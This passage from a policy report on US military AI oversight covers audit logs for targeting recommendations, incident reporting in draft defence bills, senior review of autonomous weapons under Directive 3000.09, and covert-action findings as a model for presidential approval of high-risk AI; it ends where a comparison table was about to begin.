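To reconstruct one recommendation to strike a target, an investigator needs at least the following.

| What to keep | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | A later version may behave differently |
| Inputs, with the date of each | The model may have misread good information or correctly read old information |
| Exact output | A language model may give a different answer if someone repeats the question |
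| Confidence score | A low score should have prompted a second look |
| Alternatives shown, in order | The operator could choose only from what was on the screen |
| Operator's action and time taken | Five seconds and five minutes suggest very different amounts of checking |

Several of these are less helpful than they look. A version number is useful only if the agency or the supplier keeps a working copy of that version. Even then, the agency may know little about it. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that an Air Force office told GAO its suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or other characteristics. A confidence score of 91% means little unless the model was right about 91% of the time when it gave that score in tests. The time an officer took is only an upper limit on how long they spent looking at the evidence.

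Leaving out one field can make the rest of a log useless. Suppose targeting software recommends a strike on a warehouse at the edge of a town. The log records that model version 4.2 used the "latest drone image of site 4471" and labelled the building a rocket store with 91% confidence. The software also showed two other possible targets. An officer approved the strike after 40 seconds. The strike killed nine people, and the warehouse held flour.

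The log doesn't record when the drone took the image, even though it looks complete. The software also replaces its image of a site whenever a new one arrives, and no other copy of the old image exists. Investigators who follow the link for site 4471 therefore see the latest image, which shows a crater, instead of the earlier one.

Two explanations fit the log equally well. The image may have been three weeks old, taken when a militia did keep rockets in the warehouse. In that case the model identified the rockets correctly, and the fault lies in the database that supplied an old image without a warning. Or the drone may have taken the image that morning, and the model misclassified pallets of flour as crates of rockets. In that case the model is faulty, and someone should recheck every other "rocket store" it has found. The investigators can't judge the officer either, because they don't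 know whether the screen showed rockets or flour.

If the Pentagon guesses wrong about the cause, it might retrain a working model while the database keeps supplying old images, or clean up the database and leave a faulty model running. A general who told Congress that the cause was unknown would be telling the truth, and further questioning would reveal nothing more. Saving the image and its date would have shown which was at fault, and would have taken only a few megabytes of storage.

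When software sorts intelligence, the log must also cover what analysts never saw. Suppose software sorts a million intercepted calls and shows analysts the top 1,000. If the call announcing an attack was number 40,000, investigators couldn't learn that from a log of those 1,000. The agency would also have to keep the rankings of the other 999,000 calls, and recordings of at least a random sample of them, so that someone could listen to them later. Keeping recordings can conflict with privacy rules that make the NSA destroy some of the Americans' communications it collects by accident. A sensible compromise might be to delete the call but keep its ranking and the model version, although investigators could then show only that the software had ranked the call low, not why.

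### What the bills would make the Pentagon record

The version of the defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June would require records of "target selection data and logic" for the systems it covers, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The language largely follows a bill from two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it, which suggests that keeping records is less divisive than restricting weapons.

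The supplier could argue that the flour warehouse log satisfies that rule, since it names the image and gives the model's output. Schiff's bill in the U.S. Senate is stricter. It also requires a record of the operator's actions, and the log must have enough detail "to enable post-engagement review of compliance", so a log that a reviewer can't use doesn't comply. But a reviewer might find that the officer followed the law based on what was visible at the time and still not know why the software was wrong. If Congress wants agencies to fix such errors, it should also require enough detail to find their cause. The bill's record-keeping rule applies only to weapon systems, so even then it might not cover software that recommends targets from a headquarters.

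The House Armed Services Committee's draft would have the Pentagon write its own rules on "auditability" for both weapons and decision-support systems. Those rules would cover more software but let the Pentagon decide what a log contains. All these drafts predate the text the two chambers negotiated in December, which may have changed or dropped their provisions.

### Reporting what went wrong

The House text is more detailed on incidents than on logs. Its section 1501 would set up one Pentagon-wide programme for AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Incidents would include events in which an AI system causes unintended harm, operates outside its approved limits or materially degrades a mission, as well as near misses, in which the system's behaviour could foreseeably have caused significant harm. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit or that could otherwise lead to serious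 trouble.

Staff would have to report both "promptly" to a single official, though the text sets no deadline in hours or days. The official would sort them by whether they need a response from the whole department, one programme or a local unit. For incidents that need a department-wide response, the Pentagon would have to write a corrective plan and confirm that staff had carried out any fixes in it before continuing to use the system. It wouldn't have to show that the fixes worked. Even so, the rule gives officials a reason to classify an awkward incident as a problem for one programme, since the system can then stay in use while they decide what to do.

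The flour warehouse would be a difficult case even under this definition. If the model misread the picture, the AI system plainly contributed to the harm, but a commander could say that the person who approved the strike caused it. If the picture was old, the model worked as designed, and the commander could also say that a database isn't an AI system. The near-miss clause might still cover both versions, because it applies to what the system's behaviour "could have" led to, regardless of who was to blame. It would be simpler for Congress to cover any serious error in a decision that an AI system informed, whatever caused the error.

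The same definition could cover intelligence errors at the NSA or the NGA, such as a mistranslation that changes the meaning of a report, if officials agree that the error materially degraded a mission. It wouldn't cover the CIA. Each year from 2027 to 2031, the armed services committees and the defence appropriators would receive a count of the reports, a breakdown of how officials had classified them, and a summary of trends. They wouldn't automatically receive individual reports, so a strike that killed nine people could appear only as part of a total.

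The Senate committee's text would create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Schiff's bill would put a similar repository under the Pentagon's operational test office, which has experience finding faults in weapons but may not have the staff to run it. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

Near misses are worth recording because they should be far more common than disasters. If officers reject 50 wrong targets for every wrong one they approve, a repository that collects only bad strikes contains one example of an error instead of 51. Analysts who study the rejected targets might find that the software makes the same mistake at every flour mill.

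NSPM-11 does much less. It defines "AI incident response" as preparing for and dealing with performance problems and data losses, then never uses the term again, though the classified annex or the missing policy may. Without a duty to report incidents, reporting depends on the Pentagon's own habits, which aren't encouraging. GAO has recommended that the Pentagon require officials to collect lessons from buying AI, which is much easier than collecting lessons from using it in combat. For its October report, GAO also surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon from June to August 2025 about one AI use each. Seven said they would continuously monitor the system's outputs once it was in use, but three didn't know, EconoTimes reports. Ten cases can't represent the whole department, but an office that doesn't monitor a system will find few incidents to report.

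### Burden, secrecy and under-reporting

The software can write logs by itself, so the objection that troops in combat have better things to do than keep records mostly doesn't apply to logs. A headquarters that makes 1,000 recommendations a day and stores 5 megabytes for each needs 5 gigabytes of storage a day. Adding a minute of video to each, at 100 megabytes a minute, brings this to about 105 gigabytes a day, or 38 terabytes a year, which fits on a few large hard drives.

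The objection is stronger for a drone whose radio link the enemy has jammed, because the drone has to store its log on board and the log may be destroyed with it. Incident reports also take people's time. A unit could immediately send a few lines naming the system, the place and what seems to have gone wrong, then write the rest when the fighting allows, as long as the software keeps the log until then. Software that overwrites its log after 30 days may erase it before the unit writes the full report.

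A more serious worry is that these records would collect secrets in one place. An inventory would show a foreign spy which tools the United States relies on, and an incident repository would show how to fool them. If it recorded that the model mistakes covered flour for rockets, an enemy could put covered flour beside a hospital to draw a strike. Hackers do target central stores of sensitive records. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had taken background-check files on 21.5 million people from its personnel office.

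The House text calls for procedures to protect what people submit but does not specify them. One option is to keep the details inside each secret programme and send the central official only a category and a reference number. This limits what a thief can steal but makes patterns harder to see. Two secret programmes might use the same commercial model and suffer the same failure without anyone outside them noticing. A small central team with access to both seems worth the risk, because an enemy might otherwise discover a shared weakness before the Pentagon does.

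Under-reporting is probably the hardest problem to solve. An officer who approved the strike on the flour has a strong incentive to call it bad luck. The House text would protect people who report in good faith from punishment on the basis of the report "alone", so the officer could apparently still be punished for approving the strike.

Since 1976, American pilots have been able to send confidential reports to NASA instead of the regulator that can suspend their licences. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The Pentagon could copy this system for near misses, where nobody has been hurt, but not for every incident, since an unlawful killing is much graver than flying at the wrong altitude.

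Under-reporting could make the yearly totals that Congress would receive misleading. A fall from 80 incidents to 20 might mean that the software had improved or that people had stopped reporting. Reviewers could find out which by checking a random sample of the logs. Suppose they check 200 of the 30,000 recommendations a system made in a month and find six wrong. That is 3%, which would mean about 900 wrong recommendations that month. The estimate is rough because the sample is small, but the true number is very likely above 300 and could be well over 1,000. Officers may have caught many of these errors, but if the programme received only 12 reports that month, including near misses, the committee would know not to trust the programme's totals.

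Such a check requires access to logs even when nobody has reported a problem. The House text provides for access only "as necessary to support analysis and response", which most naturally means after someone has reported one.

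## Review inside the executive before a system is used

Logs and incident reports help once a system is in service, but officials can also examine a system beforehand and block its use. For weapons, the Pentagon does this mainly through senior review under Directive 3000.09, whose latest public version dates from January 2023.

### Which weapons need senior review

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) exempts four groups of weapons from senior review. Any other autonomous weapon needs it. The exempt groups are:

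- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- weapons that protect bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, from very fast or very large attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they fire only at equipment, such as incoming missiles;
- supervised weapons that fire at equipment to protect uncrewed vehicles or vessels;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as a microwave beam that disables a drone's electronics.

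Suppose the Army wants a drone that searches 20 square kilometres for half an hour and attacks any mobile missile launcher it finds. The drone needs senior review because it picks its own targets, is not defensive and can kill people. It would still need review if it also had a mode in which an operator picks each launcher, because the directive covers weapons with both modes. Commanders also need specific approval to use or modify a weapon in ways that go beyond the exemptions.

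This partly deals with drones like Anduril's Altius, which may be able to do more on their own than soldiers let them. But the exemption depends on whether anyone "intended" the weapon to work autonomously. A service could buy a drone with an autonomous mode, say it will never switch that mode on, and argue that no review is required.

The service that wants the weapon largely decides for itself whether an exemption applies. AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a copy of the directive in an archive of AI policies, requires documentation of that decision before development and again before fielding, but names no outside official who must confirm it.

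### Two rounds of signatures

A weapon that needs senior review goes through it twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the second-highest military officer, must all approve it before formal development, which starts once a preliminary design is finished. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research under secretary, and all three officials must approve the weapon.

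| Subject | What they must verify before development | What they must verify before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows "appropriate levels" of it | Demonstrations have shown that controls, training and tactics allow it |
| Time and place | The weapon finishes its attack within the limits its commander intended, or stops or asks an operator | No separate check |
| People and objects that are not targets | The design and planned use account for the risk to them | No separate check |
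| Failure and tampering | The design makes both less likely and less harmful | Protections are in place, and someone will monitor changes in data, use and surroundings |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, and engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Operators | No separate check | They have adequate training and can easily switch functions on and off |
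| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | The full legal review is complete |

Reviewers must also check at both stages that any AI fits the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI.

The directive doesn't set a maximum error rate. If three of the 100 vehicles the launcher drone attacked in tests were fuel lorries, that 3% error rate might be acceptable in an empty desert but not on a motorway. The directive calls for a standard that fits the possible consequences, and it defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The three officials decide what is acceptable, so a legislator who hears that a weapon "passed senior review" should ask which error rate they accepted and where they expected the weapon to be used.

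Fielding means putting a weapon into operational use. The definition includes prototypes but leaves out tests, exercises and experiments. A commander who tries out a new drone in a war zone might call that an experiment and so treat it as outside the definition.

An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or likely enemy countermeasures change enough to fall outside the earlier approval. Training the drone to attack radars as well would clearly require one. An update that helps the drone find more launchers but also makes it mistake more lorries for them is harder to judge, and depends on how broadly officials worded the first approval.

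A working group prepares the reviews and supports the three officials, but has no vote. The policy under secretary's office chairs it, and its members come from the research, acquisition, legal, AI and testing offices and the Joint Staff. If a service asks, the group also advises on whether a weapon needs review and what problems to expect. Members must be federal employees or serving troops, which excludes suppliers but also independent experts.

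In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials who take part in the reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense for a waiver. The directive doesn't define urgency, limit how long a waiver lasts or require a review afterwards, although a law passed in 2025 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of each waiver. The waiver covers only the senior review. The duties to test the weapon and have lawyers examine it are in other parts of the directive, so they still apply, but after a waiver none of the reviewing officials has to check that anyone carried them out.

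### Legal review and operational testing

Senior review depends on two other reviews that leaders can easily confuse with it. In a legal review, lawyers check whether buying or modifying a weapon complies with domestic and international law, especially the law of war. The directive requires a legal review for every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, including those exempt from senior review. A favourable review of the launcher drone would mean that a commander could use it lawfully in at least some circumstances, but not that any particular strike would be lawful. The lawyers would also have to rely on the engineers' figures for how often the drone confuses lorries with launchers.

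Operational testing examines whether a weapon works when ordinary troops use it in conditions like those of war, including enemy jamming and decoys. The directive requires realistic testing for all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, regardless of how the Pentagon buys them. Congress created a separate office for operational testing in 1983 because many members thought the services tested their own weapons too leniently. Its director is independent of the officials who buy weapons but works for the secretary of defense.

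The testing office sets standards for all these weapons but approves test plans only for the largest programmes and others it has chosen to oversee. The office may never review a cheap drone that one service buys in small batches, even if the drone is more autonomous than any weapon under its oversight.

A weapon could pass both of these reviews and still be a bad idea. The launcher drone might be lawful and accurate, but a nuclear-armed rival might think the United States was using it to hunt for the rival's nuclear missiles. The under secretary for policy is there to raise that kind of objection, which lawyers and testers normally wouldn't.

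The testing office has been losing capacity as this work grows. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 46 staff, roughly half its previous size. A proposed two-thirds budget cut, reported by the Arms Control Association, would shrink it further. If Congress approves the cut, the senior reviewers will still receive test results, but more of those results will come from the services that want the weapons.

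### Software that recommends targets

The directive doesn't require any of these three reviews for Maven, because it doesn't apply to "systems that are not weapon systems". But its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes software that alerts operators to possible targets or ranks the ones they have selected. The Pentagon must therefore test such software and have lawyers review it if it runs inside a missile launcher, as part of the weapon, but the directive doesn't require either step if the same software runs at headquarters and sends targets to a hundred launchers.

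Maven must still meet the Pentagon's ordinary rules for buying and securing software, but those rules don't require three senior officials to certify that its operators can exercise real judgment when they have 86 seconds for each target. Extending the directive to decision-support systems wouldn't by itself add that requirement. Because a person approves each target, these systems would probably count as semi-autonomous, so they would get testing and legal review but remain exempt from senior review. Congress or the Pentagon would have to write a new rule requiring senior review for them.

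Directive 3000.09 lets senior officials approve weapons that attack without further action by an operator, and it does not protect anyone from a bad recommendation by Maven. In *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a report by the Washington news outlet NOTUS, a Pentagon official gave a misleading account of the directive, saying that under it a human operator had always been in the loop when troops used autonomous capabilities.

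Congress started to fill this gap in the NDAA for fiscal 2026. Section 1533 orders a team of Pentagon technology officials to write a standard framework for assessing the AI models the department uses, according to *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). The framework must cover performance, testing, documentation, security and compliance with ethical principles. The depth of each assessment depends on the risk of the final use, so the same language model could face light checks for drafting emails and heavy ones for drawing up target lists.

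The framework isn't due until June 2027, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. A supplier that releases a new model every two months would release about nine between June 2026, when the team was due to start work, and the end of 2027. The law also sets no minimum level of performance, so a poor result wouldn't automatically stop anyone from using a system.

The definition of a "major" system is a bigger problem, because it includes only systems with at least 500 users a year in the Pentagon. Maven surely qualifies, but a secret targeting tool with 40 users doesn't, even if it recommends a thousand strikes a day. The Army's exercises with Maven suggest that AI makes such small teams more likely, and Basumallik and colleagues point out that the most powerful systems may be available to very few people. It would be better to base the threshold on how many decisions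 a system influences.

### What intelligence agencies review

The directive covers only weapons, and it binds the NSA and the NGA but not the CIA. No published rule requires senior officials from several offices to approve software that ranks intercepts, nominates people for surveillance or drafts a warning for the president.

The agencies have weaker rules. In 2020 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued ethical principles for AI, with questions for staff to ask about a system's purpose, data and testing. These are guidance, and nobody has to sign anything before a system is used. NSM-25's framework, which is no longer in force, went further by requiring agencies to assess and test high-impact AI.

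NSPM-11 orders three replacements: a policy for AI in national security systems, which is still unpublished, a joint strategy on AI risk, and standard testing methods. The White House asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for the strategy and the testing methods by 3 October 2026. White House officials review both before publication, and the testing methods can stay classified.

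If the CIA and the NSA used the same method to measure how often a model leaves important facts out of a summary, a White House aide could compare the two agencies. But a common testing method doesn't determine who may stop a system that scores badly. An agency could run every test correctly, find that its software misses one urgent call in 20, and still let the person who ordered the software approve its use.

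Agencies may have strict internal review boards that they don't discuss in public. Leaders can find out by asking each agency who can refuse a new AI tool and when that person last refused one.

### From "any lawful use" to NSPM-11

Two orders in 2026 changed the conditions for these reviews. In one, an AI strategy memo issued on 9 January, Hegseth told Pentagon buyers to put a clause allowing "any lawful use" into their AI contracts within 180 days. Suppliers that accept the clause can't forbid any legal use. Basumallik and colleagues quote the memo's statement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

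The clause removed one outside check, which was a supplier's ability to set its own limits and object to a use that Pentagon officials had approved. That kind of objection is roughly what led to the dispute with Anthropic. There are good reasons not to rely on companies for this check. Nobody elected them, they see only part of what the military does with their products, and a general can't plan an operation around software that may not carry out an order. But without their limits, more depends on review inside the government.

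Directive 3000.09 is a policy, not a law, so "lawful" is a weaker limit than it sounds. If the Pentagon fielded the launcher drone without senior review, it would breach its own policy but not necessarily any statute. The secretary could also rewrite the policy, and a supplier that had agreed to "any lawful use" would then have no contractual reason to object.

NSPM-11 followed on 5 June and extended the approach to the intelligence agencies. It has four "pillars":

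- **Adoption:** agencies should bring in advanced AI quickly and remove unnecessary barriers to using it.
- **Adaptation:** they should draw on commercial and open-source models from many suppliers, and customise or build their own where those don't suit.
- **Assurance:** AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test it rigorously. No company may be able to disable a system or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.
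- **Accountability:** agencies may not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads answer for this.

The rule about changes could help reviewers a lot. If a supplier must get approval before materially changing a model, the Pentagon has an obvious time to repeat its tests, though the memo doesn't require it to.

The accountability pillar covers less than its name suggests. It gives commanders duties concerning free speech, bias, privacy and civil liberties, mostly those of Americans. It doesn't mention mistaken strikes on foreign civilians, although the law of war still covers those. The memo's only mention of human oversight is an accusation that competitors neglect it.

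NSPM-11 also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. An agency head can make an exception for up to a year, but must personally report it to two senior White House officials within 30 days. These rules are stricter than those for fielding an autonomous weapon without review under Directive 3000.09, which sets no time limit on waivers and does not require that they be reported to the White House.

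Some of the rules are secret. A classified annex to the memo was due within 90 days to address "sensitive national security issues". The annex may contain stricter controls than the public text, or exceptions to it.

### Whether the Pentagon has rewritten the directive

NSPM-11 set a 90-day deadline for updating Directive 3000.09. Just Security described the update as pending in July 2026. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new version was public by early December.

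The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a version that the public can't read. Secrecy would be a change of practice, because the department published the 2023 directive on its website. Members of Congress should be able to tell which happened, because, as Basumallik and colleagues note, a law from fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive. The 2023 version should still apply until the Pentagon replaces it, because an order to update a directive doesn't cancel it.

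Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded Project Maven, thought that 90 days was enough for modest changes but too short for a proper overhaul. He told Breaking Defense, in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, that AI companies were waiting to see whether the revision would be reasonable. A delay in issuing the directive may therefore be a good sign if the Pentagon is using the time to think the changes through.

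The Pentagon is already expanding its use of autonomous weapons. In September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that planners aim to send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January and to have the command begin operating by October 2027. The command may therefore be set up before anyone outside the Pentagon knows which review its weapons will need.

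### The case for speed and the case against

The administration argues that delay leads to deaths. If a drone could destroy a launcher before the launcher fires at an American base, every month of paperwork leaves the people on that base exposed. NSPM-11 blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed adoption. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that a policy for this technology can be out of date within six months.

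Delay is a weak argument against senior review of new weapons. The directive already exempts most weapons that defend bases and ships, which troops under attack need soonest, and a single official can waive the review for the rest. The Pentagon also hasn't shown publicly that senior review, rather than contracting or security checks, delays weapons.

The concern about delay is much stronger for updates. If an enemy starts covering its launchers with painted canvas, engineers may need to change the drone's software within days. A change large enough to fall outside the earlier approval needs two new reviews by some of the busiest people in the Pentagon. Reviewers could avoid much of this delay by approving a range of changes in advance, along with the tests each new version must pass. The drone could then get a new algorithm every week, provided that the new versions didn't attack lorries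 more often.

The administration also argues that the chain of command already provides accountability. The Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS said that responsibility for using an AI tool lawfully rests with the operator and the chain of command, not with the software. This is a sensible rule for assigning blame, since software can't be punished, but it doesn't show whether the software works. The officer who approved the strike on the flour warehouse was responsible for it but had no way to know how often the model misclassified flour as rockets. Someone has to measure that error rate before the system is used.

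Critics worry that the rewrite will weaken human control. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth in June to ask what the Pentagon was considering. He told NOTUS that taking people out of decisions to kill makes it easier to kill and therefore to go to war. The privacy group EPIC says that NSPM-11 "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. Shanahan supports moving fast but told Breaking Defense that "speed without proper test and evaluation is a catastrophe waiting to happen".

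Experts who know the directive well are less worried than the politicians. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version, sees more continuity than change in NSPM-11 and says that the department had announced an update before the president ordered one. He trusts the military to want reliable weapons, because commanders don't like equipment that doesn't work as intended. Shanahan also sees no dramatic break and thinks the memo emphasises the right things about testing and control.

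Horowitz's argument is convincing for failures that troops notice, such as a drone that crashes or attacks its own side, but less convincing for errors that mostly hurt other people. If a targeting tool marks too many buildings as military, the commander sees a longer target list and may think the tool is doing well.

### What Congress may write into law

A president can order the Pentagon to rewrite a directive but can't do the same with a statute. Legislators in both chambers therefore used the NDAA for fiscal 2027 to set rules for military AI. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, interprets both versions of the bill partly as an attempt to limit the Pentagon's power over policy. Requiring senior review by law would also give "any lawful use" a firmer meaning, because skipping the review would then be unlawful.

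The Senate committee's text went further than the House's. It drew mainly on the bill by Coons and Reed, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026). According to Small Wars Journal (2026), an amendment from Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, would put Directive 3000.09 into law and effectively override the president's order to rewrite it. The committee approved the whole bill 18 to 9. Kelly voted against it, partly because of its $1.15 trillion price.

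Small Wars Journal also says the amendment would block the removal of people from the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. That claim is overstated if the amendment only puts the directive into law, because the directive lets officials approve weapons that choose and attack targets on their own. The Coons-Reed bill also makes more significant changes to the review than the word "codify" suggests.

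| | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Coons-Reed bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves development | Under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman | Under secretary for research alone, and before prototyping too |
| Who approves fielding | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, and the vice chairman | Under secretary for research, after consulting the vice chairman |
| How long approval lasts | No time limit | Three years |
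| Target-recommending software | Not covered | Arguable |
| Waivers | The deputy secretary can waive the whole senior review | The under secretary for research can waive an updated legal review |

The bill's biggest change is to replace three approvals with one. It drops the under secretary for policy, the official most likely to object that a weapon could start a war. The under secretary whose approval would still be required has also overseen the Pentagon's AI office since August 2025, so the person responsible for getting the department to use AI would decide whether an AI weapon was ready.

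The three-year limit is an improvement, because systems that the Pentagon approved or exempted years ago would need a new review. But a model that changes every two months would go through about 18 versions in that time. The bill treats a "substantially similar variant" as approved, even though a small change to the code can greatly change how a system behaves.

The bill is unclear about whether its reviews cover decision-support systems such as Maven. The reviews apply to any "artificial intelligence capability" as well as to autonomous weapons, and the first category seems to include Maven. But the bill's list of exceptions, which is supposed to contain kinds of autonomous weapon, includes systems "that are not weapon systems", an entry copied almost word for word from the directive. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that this entry exempts Maven, and a committee lawyer could reply that it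 has no effect because no autonomous weapon fits it. Congress could settle the matter by deleting the entry.

The waiver also needs better drafting. It would let the under secretary "temporarily" skip an updated legal review "for longer than one year" during a conflict or for a compelling national interest. The drafters may have meant to set a limit, but the wording allows waivers of more than a year and sets no maximum. The current directive does not let anyone waive legal review.

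The bill requires more testing than the directive does. The operational testing office would have to ensure that every covered system works in realistic conditions, including small programmes that it doesn't oversee now. Office of Senator Coons' *RAIDA One Pager* (2026), the sponsors' summary, describes this as rigorous testing before fielding. The bill requires a plan for these tests early on, but its list of checks before fielding doesn't require the under secretary to look at the results, which the directive does require. An office that loses two-thirds of its budget also can't test many more systems.

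The House text is shorter than the Senate's. Basumallik and colleagues say it would give the Pentagon a year after enactment to update its policies on autonomous weapons, including the directive. Those policies would have to preserve human responsibility for the use of force and identify the commanders or operators who authorise, supervise and can end it. These requirements would help assign blame afterwards, but the Pentagon would still decide who reviews a system and what they must see. The House text does, however, name software that supports or recommends decisions about force, so it covers Maven more clearly than the Senate text does.

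The best law would combine the House's coverage of decision-support systems with the directive's requirement of three signatures. In October, Allison McManus, in the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, was still urging Congress to put strong safeguards in the final bill.

It isn't clear how much of either chamber's review provisions survived the negotiations. The Senate Armed Services Committee didn't mention AI when it announced the agreed text. The research and testing title of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has sections on the testing office's deputy directors and annual reports, regional test sites and a faster testing route for some programmes, but none on senior review of autonomous weapons. The House had put its AI weapons provision in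 a much later title, though, so its absence from this one is only weak evidence that negotiators dropped it.

### Reviewers who work for the customer

Every official who approves a weapon under the directive works for the secretary of defense or advises him, as does the deputy secretary who grants waivers. If the secretary wants a weapon quickly, an under secretary who refuses to sign is delaying a superior.

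Requiring three signatures was a reasonable response to this. The three officials have somewhat different concerns. The policy office worries about allies and escalation, the acquisition office has to maintain the weapon for decades, and the vice chairman represents the troops who will be near it. One official may object to a flaw that another would overlook. Any one of them can refuse approval, so a weapon's supporters have to persuade all three.

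This review works best when the secretary has no strong view about the weapon, but Hegseth has one about autonomous weapons. Vincent reports that the two officials planning the Autonomous Warfare Command answer directly to Hegseth, and that their memo says he can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't pass the legislation they want. An under secretary who found a serious fault in the command's first drone swarm would have to advise Hegseth to delay his own project.

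Reviewers inside the department have the necessary clearances and can ask for a design change before anyone has spent much money. Engineers may also be more candid with colleagues than with a hostile committee. An outsider might need months to find a problem that a member of the working group spots in the first meeting. Replacing internal review with outside review would lose many of these advantages.

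Leaders could instead ask what changes the reviewers demanded, which is better evidence that they are willing to say no than the number of approvals. If the three officials approved 30 weapons out of 30, they may have signed everything, or the services may have learned not to submit weak designs. If a committee learned that reviewers had required shorter search times, smaller search areas or more tests for 12 of the 30, it would have good reason to think that the review was working. It should be suspicious if they required no changes at all.

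The committee should ask the same about weapons that never reached the three officials. The services already have to document why an exemption applies, so the Pentagon could let the testing office or the policy office check those decisions. It could start with drones that have an autonomous mode their owners say they don't intend to use.

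## Approval by the president

Senior Pentagon officials conduct the final review of autonomous weapons, and no published rule requires them to tell the president when they approve one. American law does require the president's own signature for covert action, and Deeks would extend that requirement to high-risk AI.

### How a president approves a covert action

A covert action is an attempt to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the US government's role. The president must approve it in a finding, a document stating that the action is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. Section 3093 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, sets out this procedure.

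For example, the CIA might want to cripple the computers of a network that smuggles missile parts and make the damage look like an ordinary fault. The finding would have to name every agency that would fund the operation or play a significant part in it, and state whether outsiders, such as a foreign phone company, would take part. It couldn't authorise a breach of the Constitution or any statute, or approve anything that had already happened.

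According to the CIA's internal regulation, *AR 2-3 (U) Covert Action* (2017), only the president can authorise the operation, and in peacetime only the CIA may run it unless he decides that another agency would do better. The CIA blacked out its vetting steps before releasing the document. Outside the agency, several administrations have had a group of lawyers from different departments check draft findings. The National Security Council must then send the president a recommendation that includes all dissents. If the State Department objects that the smugglers share a server with a hospital in a friendly country, the president should see that objection before he signs.

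In an emergency the president can approve an action orally, but someone must record the decision at the time, and a written finding must follow within 48 hours. If the CIA later wants to attack the network's computers in a second country, the president signs a memorandum of notification, which amends the finding. The congressional intelligence committees receive these documents, usually before the action starts. A companion section of the code also bars agencies from spending money on a covert action until the finding exists.

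### Why Congress insisted on a signature

Early in the Cold War, a president could approve a covert action without leaving a clear record. By the end of the Eisenhower administration, a committee of senior officials called the Special Group reviewed and approved the CIA's programmes (Office of the Historian, *Note on U.S. Covert Actions*). In 1974, after revelations about secret operations in Southeast Asia, Congress barred the CIA from spending money on a covert action until the president had found it important to national security, according to Best's history for Congress, *Covert Action* (2011).

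The next year a Senate committee under Frank Church investigated plots to kill foreign leaders, including Fidel Castro. The committee examined whether CIA officials had needed express approval for the plots, and whether they had asked for it or received it. It couldn't establish how high in the government people knew of the plots, partly because officials had used hints and euphemisms that let a president deny everything later. The 1974 law was already in force, but the inquiry provided the best argument for it by showing that, without a signature, nobody could tell whether the president had ordered the plots or the CIA had acted on its own.

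The Iran-Contra affair showed how officials could get around the rule. In November 1985 the CIA helped arrange a secret flight of American-made missiles to Iran. Cinquegrana's *Dancing in the Dark* quotes what the CIA's deputy director, John McMahon, said when he learned that his staff had provided an agency-owned airline for the flight: "damn it, we can't do that without a Finding." President Reagan then signed a finding that approved the flight retroactively, and his national security adviser, John Poindexter, later destroyed it. The rule led McMahon to demand a signature, but too late to affect the decision. If Bruemmer and Silverberg are right to conclude that the CIA's employees acted within the law of the time, the law was too weak.

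In 1987 Reagan issued a directive that required written findings and banned retroactive ones. His White House also barred the National Security Council's staff from running covert actions, as some of them had in the Iran-Contra affair. Senior officials had to review every finding at least once a year, and a finding generally lapsed unless the president renewed it within 30 days of the review. But Best points out that a later president could cancel these rules without asking Congress.

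Congress therefore put the main rules into law. President George H. W. Bush vetoed the first attempt in 1990, partly over how soon he would have to tell Congress about an action. According to Conner's *Intelligence Oversight*, it was the first time a president had vetoed an intelligence authorisation bill. He signed a nearly identical bill in August 1991. The law kept the ban on retroactive findings but not the yearly expiry, so a finding can now stay in force for decades.

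### What the AI determination would contain

Deeks's proposed law would require the president to sign an "AI determination" before authorising a high-risk AI tool. The table compares this determination with a finding and applies it to the earlier hard case of cyber defence software that traces an intruder and disables the server the attack came from.

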